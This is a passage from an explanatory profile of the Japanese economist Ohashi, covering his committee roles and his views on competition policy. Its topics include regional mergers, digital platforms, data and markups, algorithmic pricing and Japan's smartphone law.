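He took on more responsibility while he was dean of GraSPP, from April 2020 to spring 2022. He chaired a study group on fair competition, where the JFTC was an observer, and another on the governance of telecommunications companies, whose members included cybersecurity specialists and lawyers. He was also an ordinary member of a working group on competition rules, where the JFTC and the Consumer Affairs Agency were observers.

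The ministry's rosters from after he became a vice president of the university list him as deputy chair of a fair competition working group and as a member of a group on universal service. Universal service is the principle that basic telecommunications should be available everywhere at a reasonable price, even where providing them loses money.

In 2025, Ohashi held posts under two councils with similar names. He was deputy to the economist Yosuke Okada in the telecommunications business policy division of the Information and Communications Council. He sat on the Market Verification Committee under a separate council that also covers the postal service. In July 2025, the committee had four other members and seven expert members, including economists, lawyers, engineers and an accountant.

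By December 2025 he was leading both that committee, which reviewed telecommunications markets in general, and a smaller expert committee under it, which reviewed mobile services from the customer's side. The smaller committee's seven other participants included a consumer group's executive and several industry analysts.

### Digital markets

Ohashi's research interests include digital platforms, but he was not a member of the government's main expert group on them in December 2022 or July 2024, the two dates for which a roster is known. This working group of the Digital Market Competition Council, led by the Kyoto University economist Takanori Ida, had the same ten members on both dates. During that period it also had observers for a review of competition in mobile ecosystems, the combinations of phones, operating systems and app stores that companies such as Apple and Google control.

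## What has he said about competition, digital platforms and AI?

Ohashi has written newspaper articles about digital platforms since at least 2017. His broadest account of competition policy is a 2021 book, *競争政策の経済学* ("The Economics of Competition Policy"). Its subtitle lists population decline, digitalization and industrial policy (government support for particular industries). In June 2021, he presented the book's argument in a RIETI talk with the same title.

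### Free choice as the basis of competition

Ohashi began his slides for the talk with the purpose of the Antimonopoly Act. The act forbids companies to restrict competition but does not order them to compete, on the view that competition arises by itself when a market works normally. He explained the main offenses by analogy with soccer. Companies in a cartel are like clubs that fix a match, and a monopolist that shuts out newcomers is like a league that admits no new clubs. When two clubs merge, the match between them disappears. Unfair trade practices are like fouls, which distort a match without ending it.

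Ohashi's central premise is that competition depends on buyers who choose freely, so protecting competition means protecting their choice. For example, if a café's customers can easily go to another one, it has to keep its prices reasonable even without an official telling it to.

Ohashi argued that two changes have made this harder. In regions that are losing population, keeping several suppliers in business can exhaust them all. In digital markets, he doubted whether people still choose freely, because a platform's operator knows far more than its users and may have no serious rival. He still thought deregulation was important, but no longer enough. He wanted a new balance between competition policy and industrial policy for the regions. He suggested co-regulation for platforms, in which the government sets the aims and works out with the companies how to meet them.

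### Mergers and services in shrinking regions

The regional problem comes from fixed costs. A bus network or a power line costs almost as much to run for 5,000 people as for 10,000, so each remaining customer has to pay more. Companies have often covered losses in thinly populated areas with profits from busy ones, and competition can end this.

Suppose a bus company earns ¥50 million a year on a city route and loses ¥40 million on its village routes, leaving a profit of ¥10 million. If a newcomer runs buses only in the city and takes half of the city profit, the company loses ¥15 million a year and has good reason to close the village routes. Villagers would then lose their bus, although city passengers would have a choice of operators. In *新たな産業フロンティアにおけるSociety 5.0の世界*, Ohashi (2019) described a real case in Okayama, where the Ryobi Group gave notice in 2018 that it would close 30 loss-making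 routes after a rival applied to run buses in its area.

He also argued in the 2019 paper that the JFTC should judge mergers differently when demand is falling. With fewer customers and the same number of suppliers, prices tend to fall anyway. An authority that still applies the standards of a growing economy may force too much competition on companies that are already weak. His example was a merger that two banking groups in Nagasaki agreed on in 2016. The financial regulator considered it appropriate, but the JFTC viewed it negatively.

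The most serious objection is that people in a shrinking region may need more protection from mergers, because few new companies want to enter a small market. Ohashi's own airline research supports this. Fares rose on the six routes that the JAL merger left with one airline, and no new airline wanted to serve them. In his 2021 slides, Ohashi also acknowledges that population decline weakens the pressure from new entrants.

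He replies that he does not want to exempt these industries from the Antimonopoly Act, since industrial policy alone would not protect consumers. In 2019 he proposed that companies planning to merge notify the ministry responsible for their industry instead of the JFTC. The JFTC would still judge the effect on competition and could argue in public for blocking the deal. If the ministry disagreed, the two would debate as equals. He suggested a neutral panel, meeting in private, in case a ministry tried to override the JFTC.

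Public debate would make it harder for a ministry to quietly favor its own industry. But the proposal would not limit prices after a merger, so it offers less protection to customers left with a single supplier.

Ohashi also wanted the JFTC to use more economics and to let its economists report directly to decision-makers. According to his paper, the JFTC had 725 specialist staff in 2018, two of whom had a doctorate in economics. The US Federal Trade Commission had 317 specialists and 79 economics doctorates.

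He later applied similar reasoning to climate policy. *持続可能な経済社会形成に向けた新たな産業政策の論点* (Ohashi, 2023) discussed petrochemical plants that exchange by-products through shared sites. One company cannot switch such a site to hydrogen by itself, but an agreement between companies to scrap old equipment together could count as a cartel. Ohashi saw a conflict between price competition today and the joint investment that future competition may require.

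### From public infrastructure to "open communities"

In *The Digital Economy & Competition Policy*, a July 2018 interview in Japan SPOTLIGHT, Ohashi compared an online mall with a department store. Both bring buyers and sellers together, but only the online operator can record what each person searched for, whether or not they bought anything. This information gives the operator a strong position in negotiations with the small companies that sell through it.

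He said that digital platforms had become "almost a public infrastructure". The network effect makes a large platform more efficient, but also tends to leave only one platform. He favored rules like those then under discussion in Europe, which would stop operators from changing small companies' contracts at will. He was more cautious about regulating data the way electricity is regulated, because the value of data depends on how people use it.

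He also expected sharing services such as Uber to widen inequality rather than reduce it, because of the information gap between operators and users.

Ohashi was more hopeful about what platforms could become in the 2019 paper on Society 5.0, the government's name for a future society that uses data and AI throughout daily life. In a village, people know who sells bad goods and can punish the sellers. A large market is open to strangers, but its prices reveal little about quality. Ohashi thought platforms could combine the two as "open communities", where anyone can enter and ratings show whom to trust, as when Uber's drivers and passengers rate each other.

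To increase its profit, a platform operator can use sellers' data to learn which products do well and then offer similar ones itself. Ohashi cited an interim JFTC survey in which about 70% of sellers on online malls reported unfair demands, such as one-sided changes to their terms. He added that a formal right to use another platform is weak protection if using it takes more effort, since even one extra click drives many people away.

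### Market share and market boundaries

The usual method of judging competition, which starts by defining a market, is also hard to apply to platforms. A common test is whether a single seller of every product in that market could profitably raise its price slightly. This test is difficult to use for a free search engine that earns its money from advertisers. A platform may also charge less than its costs while it builds up users, which can be mistaken for an attempt to drive out rivals in a traditional analysis.

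Ohashi wanted authorities to look at the evidence as a whole, as a doctor considers temperature, complexion and pulse together when making a diagnosis. He thought market shares were too crude to settle the matter quickly.

He took the same position on mobile phones in an undated written opinion for the communications ministry, *競争ルールの検証に関するWG（第38回）関係者ヒアリングについて*. A working group had asked him whether, and how, a company could still lock in customers unfairly by selling cheaply in a market where policy had already removed high cancellation fees, fixed contract periods and similar barriers to switching.

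He answered in one sentence that market share is only a screening tool, and that theory gives little basis for judging competition by share alone. For example, a carrier with 60% of customers deserves a closer look, but it may just offer the best price and lose customers as soon as it charges more. He did not say in his answer whether selling at low prices could lock customers in, which the group had asked.

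### Do companies with more data charge higher markups?

A markup is a product's price relative to the cost of making one more unit. In the United States and Europe, some economists attribute rising markups partly to "superstar" companies. These companies use customer data to improve their products, which brings them more customers and therefore more data. In a VoxEU column, Ohashi and Tsuyoshi Nakamura reported that their markup estimates for more than 40,000 Japanese companies showed no such rise from 2001 to 2016.

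Ohashi and Nakamura (2020), in *Data Assets and Firm Markups*, asked whether Japanese companies were failing to profit from their data. They used a communications ministry survey on how much data companies held in fiscal 2018 and how they used it. Of the 569 companies that replied, they could match 254 with the financial records they needed. They compared these companies' data holdings with their markups, allowing for age, size and industry.

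| Outcome | Coefficient on data held | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | 0.002 | 0.017 | No (P = 0.898) |
| Productivity | 0.015 | 0.007 | Yes, at the 5% level |

Companies with more data were more productive but did not have detectably higher markups. Using AI or other advanced methods made no significant difference. More frequent use of data seemed to strengthen the link between data and markups, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. Ohashi and Nakamura concluded that Japanese companies use data to cut costs, but not to create distinctive products that customers will pay more for.

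The productivity result is a correlation from a single year, and it may arise because well-run companies collect more data. The standard error of the markup result is so large that the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.015, the size of the productivity estimate. The result therefore does not show that data has no effect on markups.

In 2023 Ohashi suggested population decline as a reason for Japan's flat markups. As demand shrinks, some companies close or merge, and the rest gain market share but hesitate to raise prices for fear of losing still more customers. He did not test this hypothesis.

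Later studies agree more on the pattern than on its cause. *Market Power and Labor Shares*, a Cabinet Office discussion paper, also found stable markups overall and no superstar effect. In *Markups and Business Dynamism*, Kim and Kwon (2026) attributed the stagnation to slow reallocation between companies and to how costs feed into prices. Labor costs seemed especially hard to pass on. They did not find that weaker competitive pressure was responsible, which fits Ohashi's view, but their explanation does not rest on population decline.

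### AI and the smartphone law

In April 2018, Ohashi gave a presentation on AI and competition, *AI及びAIネットワーク化と競争政策・産業組織*, to a government council on AI. He warned that companies might unintentionally share a pricing algorithm with a rival, or that separate algorithms might learn to coordinate. Two hotels could then charge the same high price even if their managers had never spoken. He said the debate on how competition policy should treat such "digital cartels" had barely begun.

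By 2023 he was describing AI as a general-purpose technology, like railways or electricity, that leads to further inventions in many industries. He cited a study by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman of Chinese companies that analyzed facial images for local governments. Companies that received more images improved their AI faster. Ohashi inferred that incompatible, closed stores of data slow progress. He also wanted users to be able to switch easily between competing technologies, so that no supplier could lock them in. The study supports his point about data but does not test the benefits of switching.

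His most detailed recent statement on platforms is a June 2026 essay for the Nikkei newspaper, which RIETI translated as *Competition Policy for Smartphones*. It concerns a law that took full effect in December 2025 and applies to Apple, its subsidiary iTunes, and Google. The law bans nine kinds of conduct, including interference with rival app stores, and imposes five duties. Companies that break it can face a surcharge of up to 20% of the relevant sales.

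The law sets these rules in advance because the JFTC has difficulty detecting abuse from outside a platform. Ohashi acknowledged that rigid rules could hinder innovation, but said the law relies on what he called "public-private joint regulation." The companies report on their compliance, and the JFTC checks the reports against information from app developers and encourages voluntary changes where it finds problems. He saw early improvements in app store fees and access for outside services, though he noted that some came from compliance with foreign rules.

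Kaori Ishii, a professor at Chuo University, opposes the law in *スマホ新法を巡る諸問題*. She argues that it singles out Apple's closed business model and lets rivals use Apple's investments without paying. She also thinks it exposes consumers to harm by giving them more choices without allowing for how easily people make mistakes. Ohashi's joint regulation could soften badly designed rules, but in his essay he does not answer her point about free use of Apple's investments.

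He favors broader regulation. He wrote that lawmakers had "unduly narrowed" both this law and an earlier one on platform transparency, because the same problems can arise on computers, tablets and wearable devices.

Ohashi has said little in public about generative AI. In the Nikkei essay he wrote only that its rapid spread would keep changing competition around platforms. Two months earlier, the JFTC had raised more specific concerns about how large technology companies build generative AI into smartphone operating systems (Sakamaki, 2026, *Big Tech generative AI practices emerge as antitrust concerns, Japan study finds*).

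### When the dominant supplier is a country

In summer 2026 Ohashi applied his ideas about market power to international trade in an essay for JTTRI's magazine, *経済安全保障と競争政策* ("Economic Security and Competition Policy"). The byline lists him as a professor at GraSPP as well as in economics, which is newer evidence that he still holds both posts. His biography there also lists his membership of a government expert panel on economic security law.

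Companies usually buy from the most efficient supplier, so an economy can come to depend on one country for an essential material. That country then has bargaining power much like that of a dominant company over its customers. A competition authority can act if a dominant company, even a foreign one, unfairly refuses to sell, but it can do little when a foreign government restricts exports.

Ohashi therefore accepted stockpiles, domestic production, a wider range of suppliers and cooperation with friendly countries as ways to fill this gap. He warned that subsidies and the official selection of suppliers can themselves distort competition, and he wanted security policy to supplement competition policy where market power crosses borders. The essay gives no test for when a security risk is serious enough to justify the distortion.
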